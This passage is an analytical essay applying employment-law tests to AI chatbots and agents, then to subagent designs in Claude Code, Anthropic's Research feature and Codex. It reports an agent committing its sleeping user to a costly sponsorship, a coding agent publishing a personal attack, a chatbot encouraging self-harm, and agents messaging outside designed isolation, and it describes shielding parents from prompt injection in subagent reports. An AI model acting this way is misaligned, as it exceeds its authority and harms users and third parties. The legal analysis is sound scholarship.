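The High Court decided a second case, *ZG Operations v Jamsek*, on the same day. According to LSJ (2022), the court applied the same approach in both cases with opposite results. *Jamsek* concerned two delivery drivers who had been employees until the mid-1980s, when the company told them to buy trucks and continue as contractors. Each set up a partnership with his wife, and they drove for the company for about 30 more years. The appeal court looked at how they worked and found that they were employees, but the High Court looked at the contracts and found that they were not. The result isn't absurd, because the drivers, like Latimer, had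 taken on real assets and risks, but it shows that the choice of evidence can decide a case.

### Certainty and misleading terms

The High Court's main argument for written terms is that people should be able to know their legal position. With a written contract, the parties can in principle work out a worker's status on the first day. The leading judgment criticized weighing many factors as impressionistic, and thought that reviewing everything the parties had done would make this worse. The judges also thought that courts should enforce the rights people have agreed to, not decide what would have been fair. These are good arguments when two businesses have negotiated a contract with their own lawyers.

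The arguments for relying on written terms are weaker when a backpacker signs a form at an interview. Leggatt doubted that many Uber drivers had read their terms or, if they had, understood their purpose. The certainty that written terms provide mainly helps the company, and it has limits, since Construct won in 2004 on similar terms but lost in 2022. The exception for shams offers workers little protection because English law traditionally requires both parties to have intended the document to disguise their real agreement, and someone who signs without reading has no such intention.

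Looking at actual practice has drawbacks too. The parties may wait years while a tribunal hears evidence, and a company can arrange the practice as well as the paperwork, as Ready Mixed did with Latimer's lorry. But faking how thousands of people work every day is harder than adding a clause to their contracts.

Part of the disagreement comes from the legislation. Australia's *Fair Work Act 2009* gave "employee" its ordinary meaning, which the judges took to be the common-law one, while the British statutes define "worker" themselves. Leggatt also accepted that courts may begin with the contract in a dispute about value added tax, because businesses are generally free to choose how they organize their transactions for that tax. It therefore seems reasonable to give written terms more weight in some areas of law than in others, and the least weight where the law exists to protect people who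 had no say in those terms.

### Legislation after the two cases

Section 15AA of the Fair Work Act changed the Australian test in August 2024. A court must now determine "the real substance, practical reality and true nature of the relationship" by considering how the parties perform the contract as well as its terms. This is close to the approach of Gageler and Gleeson.

The new test applies only under that Act, which covers matters such as minimum pay, leave and unfair dismissal. Tax and pension laws that use the common-law meaning still follow the 2022 decision, so a worker's status can differ between statutes, as it can in the United States. Contractors who earn above a set threshold can opt out of the new test, which preserves some choice for people better able to bargain.

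*The art of the multifactorial test*, a note by the law firm Hamilton Locke, describes two early decisions as the first illustrations of how the test works, after a period with little or no guidance. HRD's *Fair Work finds Melbourne events worker was an employee, rejects contractor argument* reports another case, in which a company argued that a man had never been its employee and so could not have been dismissed. He had keys to its warehouse, and the company had rostered him for shifts that it then cancelled. The Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, looked beyond the parties' labels and found that he was an employee.

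The European Union has gone further for people who work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive of October 2024 requires member states to decide a person's employment status primarily by how the work is actually done, including how the platform uses automated monitoring and decision-making. States must also create a legal presumption of employment that applies when facts indicate direction and control. The platform then has to prove that the person is not an employee.

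The presumption isn't automatic, and its effect may vary between countries, because each country uses its own law and practice to determine which facts indicate control. The European Commission's original proposal listed five common criteria, any two of which would have been enough to trigger the presumption. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It does not bind the United Kingdom, but its emphasis on actual work is similar to Leggatt's.

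### Configuration and logs

The same choice of evidence arises in deciding whether a subagent is part of its parent. The configuration corresponds to the written terms, because it sets out what the subagent may see and do, while the logs record what it saw and did. Suppose the conference agent's venue subagent has instructions to use only its brief, but the logs show that it also opened the parent's notes and the guest list. It then shared more context with the parent than its instructions suggest. However, software enforces some parts of a configuration, unlike the terms of a contract. If the software gives the subagent no access to the user's email, the subagent normally cannot read it, so there is little need to check the logs. A written instruction not to read the email is more like a contract clause, since the subagent may not follow it. The configuration is therefore good evidence of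 the limits that software enforces, and the logs are better evidence of everything else. The logs alone can also mislead, because they may not show that a parent could stop its subagent at any moment if it never had a reason to do so.

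## Air Canada's chatbot and Thaler's machine: how the law has classed an organization's own AI

Two well-known cases have tested the legal relationship between an AI system and whoever runs it. Air Canada denied that it was responsible for its chatbot, while Thaler, an inventor, claimed the copyright in a picture made by his machine on the ground that he was its employer. Both lost, and the judges did not apply an employment test in either case.

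### Wrong advice about a fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same site with the opposite rule, that the bereavement policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

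Moffatt bought flights in both directions for about $1,630 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, summarized this argument in his own words as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission".

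Air Canada's argument would have failed for human staff because of vicarious liability, so calling the chatbot a servant did not help the airline. It needed to show that the chatbot was an outsider, and it offered no evidence of that.

Rivers held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

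### What the tribunal left open

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, which belongs to the company but is not a member of it. He did not decide whether the chatbot was also an agent or a servant, and he had no need to, because he found that the airline had itself been careless about what it published. The chatbot's status would have mattered in this claim only if Moffatt had needed to hold the airline liable for a wrong that was not its own.

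Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not distinguish a language model from a program that picks among prewritten answers, or a system the airline ran from one a supplier ran for it. A supplier's chatbot would probably have led to the same result, because Rivers relied on where the customer had read the answer. In *Sagaz*, by contrast, the marketing agent used the seat cover company's letterhead, and the Supreme Court of Canada still treated him as an outsider. The decisions are compatible, since *Sagaz* was about liability for another party's wrong. But they suggest that what a customer sees is good evidence of who made a statement and reveals little about how the organization behind it is structured.

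The decision also carries limited legal authority. It came from a small-claims tribunal that considered the case on paper, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. California has since gone further by statute. According to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a complete defence.

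### The machine as an employee

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an image-making system he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to the United States Copyright Office to register one of its pictures, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Office refused because no human had created the picture.

Thaler argued, among other things, that the picture was a "work made for hire". The work-for-hire rule is the American counterpart of the rule that decided who owned the engineer's book in *Stevenson Jordan*. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee creates on the job. Thaler reasoned that if the machine was his employee, he owned the copyright.

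In *Appellant's Reply Brief*, Thaler's lawyers, Abbott and Lamoureux (2024), accepted that an AI system is not a "legal employee" and cannot make a contract, but maintained that it "functionally behaves as an employee or independent contractor". They pointed out that the Copyright Act does not define "employee". Courts instead use factors from *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), in which the United States Supreme Court held that a sculptor was not the employee of the charity that had commissioned him. The main question is whether the hirer had a right to control the manner and means of the work. Other factors include who supplied the tools, where the work took place, how long the relationship lasted, and whether the hirer could assign further projects. The lawyers argued that these factors, on balance, made the machine an employee.

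They may well have been right about the factors, but a camera would satisfy them equally well. A photographer decides how to use her camera, keeps it in her studio for years and can take it to another job whenever she likes. The *Reid* factors sort people who work for others into employees and independent contractors. They will nearly always classify something the "hirer" owns as an employee, because nobody else can control it. The phrase "employee or independent contractor" also covers both groups the factors exist to separate. Contractor status would not have helped Thaler anyway, because the Act then requires, among other things, a signed agreement, and a machine cannot sign one.

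In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Copyright Act protects only works first created by a human being, and that this applies to works made for hire too. Judge Millett's opinion for the court did not go through the factors. Thaler's best argument was that companies and governments already count as authors although they are not human. Millett replied that under the Act an employer is "considered the author", not that it is the author. She read this wording as passing the rights in a human employee's work to the employer at once, so without a human author there are no rights to pass.

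The argument had already been rejected on two other grounds before the case reached her. The Copyright Office's review board found that Thaler and the machine had no contract. The trial court held that the machine had no copyright to transfer, even if Thaler was its employer. Only the board denied that the machine was an employee. The appeal court's reasoning holds whether or not a machine can be one.

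The court's wider reading of the Act did treat machines as tools. The Act presumes that a computer program has an owner, and that someone other than the machine will maintain and repair it. A commission that Congress had set up reported in 1978 that a computer, "like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument". Millett used the report to establish what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, though its description fits poorly with a system that, by Thaler's own account, had worked autonomously.

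As a fallback, Thaler's lawyers argued that if the machine was neither an author nor an employee, it must be a tool, and Thaler was the author in the way a photographer is. The court could not consider this argument because he had not raised it in time at the Copyright Office, so it never ruled on what seems the most natural classification for the machine. It did note that people may register works they make with the help of AI.

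The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). By then the employment argument was no longer part of the main question. Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter* quotes that question from the petition: whether works can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The refusal ended the case without a ruling on the merits, and Thaler has no copyright in the picture under that application.

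### Diamantis's employed algorithms

Thaler wanted his machine to count as his employee for his own benefit, whereas the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat some algorithms as employees to make their owners liable. His "labor model", set out in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), addresses a gap in corporate law. The rules that make a corporation liable for wrongs developed when only people could do its work, so a victim usually looks for an employee who did something wrong. If a bank replaces its loan officers with an algorithm that discriminates against some applicants, there may be no such employee, and the bank could reduce its liability by automating.

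Diamantis proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a corporation's employee, for purposes of liability only, if the corporation has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's conduct as it would be for a human employee's. He took the two criteria from functional accounts of employment, which look at how a working relationship operates rather than its legal form. The criteria also fit the two reasons for vicarious liability that the Supreme Court of Canada gave in *Sagaz*, since control makes deterrence possible and benefit makes it fair for the business to pay.

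Air Canada's chatbot would easily qualify under Diamantis's proposal, because the airline could correct it and presumably saved on staff by using it. Moffatt would still have won, but for a different reason. Rivers found that the airline had been careless. Under the proposal, the airline would have been liable for a misleading answer even if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly, provided that it would have been liable for the same answer from a human call-centre agent.

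The criteria of control and benefit work better for identifying a responsible company than for deciding what is part of that company. Many businesses rent a language model from the company that developed it. The developer trains the model and collects fees, while the business writes the instructions and gets the work done, so both may have substantial control and substantial benefits. A victim might welcome being able to sue both companies, but the system cannot be wholly part of both. The criteria also fit a spreadsheet, which a company controls and benefits from. This hardly matters for Diamantis's purpose, because a spreadsheet seldom does anything that would be a wrong if an employee did it. But control and benefit alone do not distinguish a member of an organization from its equipment.

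### Told what, but not how

Yiheng Yao, of Stanford University, also borrows from the law on workers, but his most important comparison is with the independent contractor. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analysed action in terms of plans, Yao asks how detailed the hirer's plan is. As in the control test, a plan that covers the worker's method suggests employment, and one that covers only the result suggests an independent contractor. In Yao's view, giving an AI agent a goal but no method is like hiring an independent contractor.

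One of his examples is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

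Yao argues that a general request to arrange access should not authorize an agent to spend that much. The agent chose its own contacts and terms, so it resembled a contractor. Yao would therefore hold the developer or deployer liable for letting the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation, and would not automatically hold the user liable. Heyneman would bear part of the loss if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts at its own discretion.

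The comparison with a human contractor is incomplete because a careless contractor pays for the harm and an AI agent cannot. Yao therefore compares the developer to someone who has equipped a contractor with dangerous tools. In effect, the developer runs the outside business, and the agent is what it supplied.

Yao does not treat every agent as a contractor. He would have courts read the log of an agent's activity and classify the particular step that caused harm, using four questions:

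- whether a person had set an overall goal
- whether a chain of subgoals and tool calls leads from that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the agent's declared scope and permissions
- whether it was a high-risk step that the agent took without confirmation

The Davos sponsorship passes the first two because it was a means, even if an unauthorized one, to the end Heyneman had asked for, and it stays in the contractor category. Yao compares an agent that replaces the user's goal with another to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for abandoning the job to pursue one's own purposes. The employer is not liable for a frolic, and Yao would make the developer liable for the defective design. His example is a companion chatbot that drifts, over many conversations, into encouraging self-harm.

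A single agent can move between these categories. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao compares the original delegation to hiring a contractor, treats the writing of the attack as closer to a frolic, and treats its publication as a contractor's act again. This loosely resembles *Stevenson Jordan*, where the court divided one man's writing between his own work and the firm's.

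### Why the two classifications differ

Suppose a company, rather than Heyneman, had run the Davos agent to get its chief executive on to a panel. The company could have set a spending limit, read the messages or switched the agent off, and it would have benefited from the publicity. The agent therefore looks like an employed algorithm under Diamantis's criteria, which would make the company liable. But the company set the goal and the agent chose how to achieve it, so under Yao's mapping the agent looks like a contractor and the company is not automatically liable.

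The two approaches differ mainly because they define control differently. For Diamantis's purpose, it is natural to count the company's power over the system, while Yao counts how far the user's plan for the task extended. Employment law mostly treats control as power. MacKenna held that a right of control matters whether or not anyone uses it, and a company that could add a line to its instructions has a right to say how the work is done. Yao's version also shares an old problem with the control test, which would class staff surgeons as contractors if applied literally.

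Yao has a reasonable reply for ordinary users. The power to direct every step means little to someone who gives an agent a job and goes to bed, and it would be strange to call a man the employer of a product he subscribes to. Diamantis's proposal would not cover Heyneman, because it is about corporations. Diamantis wants to stop a corporation from avoiding liability on the ground that no human employee acted, whereas Yao is dividing responsibility between users and developers. The two also reach the same answer when a company builds the agent it uses, because the company is then both user and developer.

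Yao classes an AI system as a pure tool when a person directs it step by step. He likens it to a contractor when the person sets only a goal, and to a professional adviser when a person follows its advice. He compares it to an employee only when it strays. Oddly, this leaves no obvious place for an employee who is doing the job properly, even though the control test treats close direction as the mark of an employee. The scheme may fairly reflect how software differs from staff, because an AI system under detailed orders is hard to tell from any other program.

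### Which agent did it?

All these approaches assume that someone can identify *the* algorithm or *the* agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt this will be easy. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve her home internet connection. The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. A smart speaker also takes part. Three months later the FBI arrives, because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs link the decision to an agent that nobody will claim, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

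An employment test examines the relationship between a hirer and a worker, so we cannot apply it to these facts until we have identified the worker. With human beings, this is usually obvious. MacKenna had to decide whether Latimer was an employee, but not whether Latimer and the relief driver were separate people. In the story, it is unclear whether the seventeen copies are seventeen workers or form one worker with the agent that spawned them, and whether the open-source agents belong with them.

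Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to the human or company behind it. Even this requires telling AI systems apart, since otherwise one system's act may be attributed to another's owner. "Thick" identification divides the systems themselves into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalize the right one.

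They explain the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, and the law must treat the twins as two agents. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law must punish them together as one agent. On this view, the right number of agents depends on how their goals are connected, not on the number of bodies or programs.

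This assumes that AI systems respond to penalties. The D.C. Circuit remarked that machines such as Thaler's do not respond to economic incentives. Arbel and colleagues think current agents are different, because they pursue goals and change course when an approach becomes harder or is blocked. That seems plausible for an obstacle mid-task. It is less clear that a fine payable next year would deter an agent that exists for ten minutes, which may be why the proposal depends on giving AI systems something lasting to lose. Arbel and colleagues would create "A-corps", companies that people own and AI systems run. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and the AI managers would have reason to give the certificate only to systems that shared their goals.

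The law does not always have to identify the AI system before it can hold anyone accountable. Rivers did not know what kind of program Air Canada's chatbot was or how many programs it consisted of, but he could still decide the case because everything on the website was the airline's. Arbel and colleagues themselves note that a corporation can be liable for an employee's wrong even when nobody knows which employee committed it. Courts do have to count the AI systems when the ones that may have caused the harm have different owners, as in the story of the home network.

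Counting agents also does not settle which of them belong together. A cook is a separate person from the restaurant's owner but still part of the restaurant, and the seventeen copies could likewise be separate agents within one organization. Employment does not depend on shared goals either. A waiter may want the restaurant to fail and still be its employee, while an accountant with her own firm may want it to do well without being one. Arbel and colleagues accept that low-level AI "employees" in an A-corp may not share the managers' goals and simply have less power. A subagent's goals can also be hard to identify. If the conference moves to another city while the venue subagent is working, and the subagent finishes its shortlist for the old city, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or may just not have learned of the move.

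## Subagents in Claude Code and Anthropic's Research feature

If the conference moves to another city while the venue subagent is still comparing buildings in the old one, the software running the agents determines whether the parent can tell it. In 2025, the lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature could not send further instructions to a subagent that had started work. But in the current version of Claude Code, a parent can correct a subagent partway through a task. Details like this play the same role for subagents as trucks, fares and rotas did in the employment cases.

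### How a lead agent divides up a question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature, which answers questions that need a lot of searching. The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, so the plan isn't lost when the window exceeds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the software cuts off text. The lead agent then writes a brief for each subagent and spawns three to five of them at once.

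Each subagent uses the results of one search to choose the next, then sends its findings to the lead. The lead combines the findings and decides whether to spawn more subagents. Once the lead has enough material, a separate agent uses the documents to add citations to the report.

A brief needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Anthropic learned this when early lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early lead agents also misjudged how many subagents a question needed, sometimes spawning 50 for a simple one. Anthropic therefore put numbers in the lead's instructions. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents with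 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

In that version, the lead waited for each set of subagents to finish. It could not steer them, and they could not coordinate with one another. The lead could therefore control them only through the brief, as a client controls a contractor. Unlike contractors, however, the subagents had no other work and no budget of their own.

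### The gain over a single agent and its cost

Anthropic compared this design with a single agent on an internal research evaluation. The lead agent and the single agent both ran on Claude Opus 4, while the subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The multi-agent system outperformed the single agent by 90.2 per cent. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the work among its subagents and found the right answers, whereas the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

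The 90.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic published neither the number of tasks nor the two scores. A gain of about 90 per cent could be a rise from 20 to 38 points out of 100, or from 50 to 95. The result also dates from June 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since.

The extra performance took many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a lead with its subagents used nearly four times as many as an agent working alone. The extra tokens probably explain much of the gain. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they put enough tokens into a problem.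 A single agent cannot simply keep using more tokens, because its context window fills up. On this account, subagents mainly let the lead agent draw on more text than it could hold at once.

### What a subagent receives in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a parent spawns a subagent by calling the Agent tool with a written brief. According to Anthropic, the brief is the only content the parent passes on, so the subagent does not receive the files the parent has read. The exception is a subagent created as a copy of the parent, which Claude Code also allows.

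Besides the brief, the software gives the subagent its standing instructions and some details about the computer it is working on. It usually also adds the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which users write rules for every agent on the project. A new subagent is a little like a temporary worker who has the staff handbook and a note from the manager but missed all the meetings. Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without the CLAUDE.md files, which makes them faster and cheaper. Anthropic advises users to have the parent repeat any rule that such a subagent must follow, such as ignoring a certain folder.

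By default a subagent gets most of the parent's tools, but never the tool for asking the user a question. The person who writes the subagent's definition can restrict its tools further, for example to those that only read files. The definition can also connect the subagent to an outside service that the parent cannot use. The subagent's resources then do not all come from the parent, although they still come from the user.

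Likewise, a subagent normally inherits its parent's permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's approval. If the parent's mode approves file edits automatically, so does the subagent's, whatever the subagent's definition specifies. But the parent cannot approve a subagent's action on the user's behalf. Similarly, a shift supervisor may direct a cashier without the authority to approve a refund.

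A subagent runs on the parent's model unless the user or the parent chooses another. Sharing a model is therefore poor evidence that one agent is part of another. The subagents in the 2025 Research test ran on a different model from their lead, and agents from two unrelated companies may run on the same one.

### What comes back, and when a subagent ends

Before the parent reads a subagent's final report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages and inserts a backslash so that the parent will not mistake the text for a real message. The report also carries a header stating that any instructions in it come from the subagent and have no authority from the user. Anthropic explains that a subagent may have read unchecked web pages or files, which can contain instructions aimed at the parent. Although the subagent uses the user's tools and allowance, its report carries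 a warning like those some companies put on external emails.

A subagent's run may also end because it reaches its turn limit, the user or the parent stops it, or an error occurs. Each spawning creates a new instance, but the parent can usually resume a finished subagent with its full history of searches, results and reasoning. Explore and Plan subagents run only once, so they can't be resumed. The software keeps subagent histories for 30 days by default.

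The parent can also message a subagent while it works, and the subagent treats the messages as part of its task. This makes the parent more like Bramwell's master. But in practice the parent sees almost nothing of the work until the report arrives, so it has little basis for criticizing the method and would mostly use this power to pass on news from elsewhere, such as the change of city. MacKenna would have counted this power as control even if the parent never used it.

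Subagents can spawn their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation.

### Copies of the parent and long-lived teammates

A *fork* is a subagent that starts with the parent's entire conversation so far, along with its instructions, tools and model. It works separately, and only its final result returns to the parent. Forks are now on by default, so Claude can start one without the user asking. Anthropic recommends a fork when a fresh subagent would need too much background to be useful. A fork also costs less than a fresh subagent for work that needs the same background, because the software can reuse its earlier processing of the parent's text.

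Some subagents keep notes. A user can give a type of subagent a folder that persists across conversations, and the software loads the beginning of the notes into each new instance's context window. A subagent that reviews code could record a project's common mistakes, and a reviewer started a month later would begin with that list. The subagent's definition and notes remain, though the instance that wrote the notes may have ended long before.

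Claude Code can also run longer-lived teams of agents, a feature that Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes as experimental and that users have to switch on. A lead agent spawns *teammates*, each a full Claude Code session with its own context window. A teammate receives a brief and the project's rules but not the lead's conversation. According to Anthropic, teammates work from a shared task list, and one that finishes a task can pick the next available one without waiting for the lead. Teammates can message each other by name, and the user can write to any of them directly.

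A teammate that runs out of work becomes idle and remains available. To end its session, the lead sends a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept or reject with an explanation. The user can also stop the teammate directly. With teams switched on, a subagent usually becomes a teammate if the parent gives it a name, so a team can form without the user asking for one. The name changes the arrangement because the software acts on it, whereas courts have refused to let the word "contractor" settle a worker's status.

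Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has many of the same features. In OpenAI's system for developers, each subagent has its own context, and the main agent can message, wait for or interrupt its subagents. According to the Codex documentation as of June 2026, Codex spawns a subagent only when the user explicitly asks. Claude Code can decide to spawn one by itself. *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2* (Vaughan, 2026), an unofficial guide, describes a setting that copies the parent's full conversation into a new subagent. Both companies therefore offer separate context windows and full copies, so knowing which product an agent belongs to is not enough to tell how much context its subagents share.

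### The dispute over shared context

The day before Anthropic published its post on the Research feature, Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that developers should generally avoid multi-agent designs. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

He imagined an agent that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its brief and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. The parent then has to combine two parts built on misunderstandings.

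Yan argued that giving both subagents the user's original request would not be enough, because in real work the request is spread over a long conversation and the parent has already learned things that affect its meaning. He therefore thought agents should share their full records. Even then, the subagents cannot see each other's work in progress, so they may make conflicting decisions about things nobody specified, such as the visual style. Yan preferred a single agent that does the steps in order. For very long tasks, he suggested adding a model that compresses the history into its key details and decisions.

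Anthropic argued that subagents need separate context windows because research involves far more reading than one window can hold. Several subagents can independently explore different directions at once and return only what is important. Working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

Anthropic and Yan disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic said that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context, and that most coding offers fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does. Yan saw the benefit of Claude Code's subagents at the time, because they mostly answered questions and kept their investigations out of the parent's context window. The disagreement arose partly because they were considering different jobs. Two subagents writing parts of the same program make many more decisions that can conflict than two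 reading about different hotels. Yan's argument about writing is persuasive, but he supported it with an invented example and no measurements.

Cognition has since changed its practice. Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that the company now runs several agents on one task but lets only one write at a time. Its review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58 per cent of them are severe. Yan said the review works best when the reviewer shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. He thought models make worse decisions when their context is long, and that a reviewer that has not seen the user's instructions is freer to question mistakes in them.

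In another experiment, Cognition let a smaller, cheaper model consult a stronger one about difficult problems. Cognition found it best to pass on a full copy of the smaller model's context, because the stronger model might otherwise give advice without the relevant facts. The smaller model was poor at identifying when to consult the stronger one, but the arrangement worked well between two strong models. Cognition also lets a manager agent spawn others for larger projects, and Yan reported that agents tended to act as if they shared information with their subagents when they did not.

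These are a company's reports about its own product. Yan gave no figures for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so we cannot tell how much the clean start helps. But the results make sense, and they suggest that the right amount of shared context depends on the job. This makes shared context a weaker sign that a subagent is part of its parent. An internal auditor is still an employee if the company keeps her out of the meetings of the people whose accounts she checks, and an outside solicitor does not become an employee by receiving the company's entire file on a dispute.

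Yan also said that subagents that only read, such as those that search the web, are more like tool calls than true collaborators. The venue subagent is one of these read-only subagents.

### The three factors with invented numbers

Suppose the conference agent has 60,000 tokens in its context window and its software allows all these arrangements. It spawns a fresh subagent to make the venue shortlist, a fork to draft the programme, and a teammate to handle the chosen building until the conference is over. The percentages in this table are invented.

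| Arrangement | Share of the parent's context received | Share of resources the parent supplied | Share of output that only the parent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh subagent | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Teammate | 10% | 90% | 60% |

The fresh subagent receives 3,000 tokens, which contain its brief and the project-wide rules. The fork receives all 60,000. The teammate starts with 3,000 tokens and gets another 6,000 in messages, but by then the lead's window has grown to 90,000.

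For simplicity, this example counts only tool calls as resources. The fresh subagent and the fork use only tools the parent also has. The teammate makes 200 calls, 20 of which go to a floor-plan service the user connected for the teammate alone. The teammate also writes ten reports, six for the lead and four for other teammates, who are arranging the catering and travel.

The factors conflict most for the fresh subagent. Like an outside supplier, it receives almost none of the parent's context, but it depends on the parent for everything it uses and produces nothing for anyone else. It seems to be part of its parent, because the decision to give it little context is about how to do the job well and, viewed from the worker's side as in *Wiebe Door*, it has no business of its own.

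Lord Wright and Mummery had good reasons for not adding up factors, and averaging the three columns would not tell us whether a subagent is a member of anything. The averages are about 68 per cent for the fresh subagent, 100 for the fork and 53 for the teammate. But a search tool that receives only a short query would score about 0, 100 and 100, for an average of 67, just one point below the fresh subagent.

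The percentages also don't measure what the parent receives. If the fresh subagent and the fork each work through 80,000 tokens of their own and send back 1,200, the parent sees 1.5 per cent of each one's work, even though the fork has the parent's whole history in its context window.

The fork's share of the parent's context also falls over time. Once the parent has added another 40,000 tokens, the fork has only 60 per cent of the parent's text. If the conference has moved to another city in the meantime, the fork lacks the most important fact. A fresh subagent started after the move, with a brief naming the new city, would be better placed than the fork despite having a twentieth of the text. The share of tokens is therefore only a rough measure of shared context.

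The teammate's 60 per cent is misleading for a different reason. Its other four reports go to agents working on the same conference, so all its output is still a step in the lead's task. In *Rutherford*, some of the boners passed their meat to a trimmer, but the boning was still part of Kaiser's line. Judged by how closely the work interlocks, the teammate may be the most embedded of the three, because the catering cannot go ahead until the floor plan arrives.

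In some ways the teammate most resembles a member of staff, since it stays for the whole project, takes on new tasks when it finishes old ones and works alongside colleagues. But it is also harder to describe as part of the lead agent, because it can take instructions directly from the user and reject the lead's request to shut down, and the lead is itself a member of the team. The teammate is similar to HMRC's violinist, who belongs to the orchestra but not to the organization that runs it. It seems to be part of the team, and the team, rather than the lead, seems to be the larger agent.

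These are features of the systems as their developers designed them, and practice can differ, as it did for the workers in *Uber*. In July 2026, agents that their developer had meant to keep isolated turned out to be exchanging messages.

### Agents created for a task and agents that already existed

The parent spawned the fresh subagent, the fork and the teammate, whereas the hotel chain's booking agent was already running. *Law at the Speed of AI* is useful on this difference, although its definition of an AI agent covers both kinds, and even an agent's "copy of itself", which describes a fork almost exactly. Blycha and colleagues also describe two technical standards that developers use to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol links an agent to tools and data, while the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate "as autonomous peers".

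A spawned subagent doesn't fit well as either a tool or a peer of its parent. It is more than a tool, at least on their definition, because it chooses its own steps towards a goal. But it is hardly a peer, since the parent wrote its brief and can stop it. The booking agent is much closer to a peer because it has its own operator.

Creation is good evidence on the own-account question. A newly spawned subagent has no earlier customers, no reputation, and normally nothing to work with except what the parent and the user have given it. The booking agent, or at least its owner, has had time to acquire all of these. Creation is also easy to check, because the software records which agent spawned which. Blycha and colleagues call it an open question whether a person who deploys an agent should face strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and whether this should extend to a whole swarm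 if that person is responsible for the agent directing it. A court that accepted this rule would need to know which agents belonged to the swarm, and could start with the spawning records.

Employment law has no test based on whether a worker existed before being hired, because every human worker did. If prior existence made a person an outsider, nobody would be an employee. Similarly, an existing agent could become part of another agent's organization, for example if its owner handed it over completely. Creating something also doesn't necessarily make it part of its creator. A company that sets up a subsidiary creates a separate legal person, which can have its own customers and debts.

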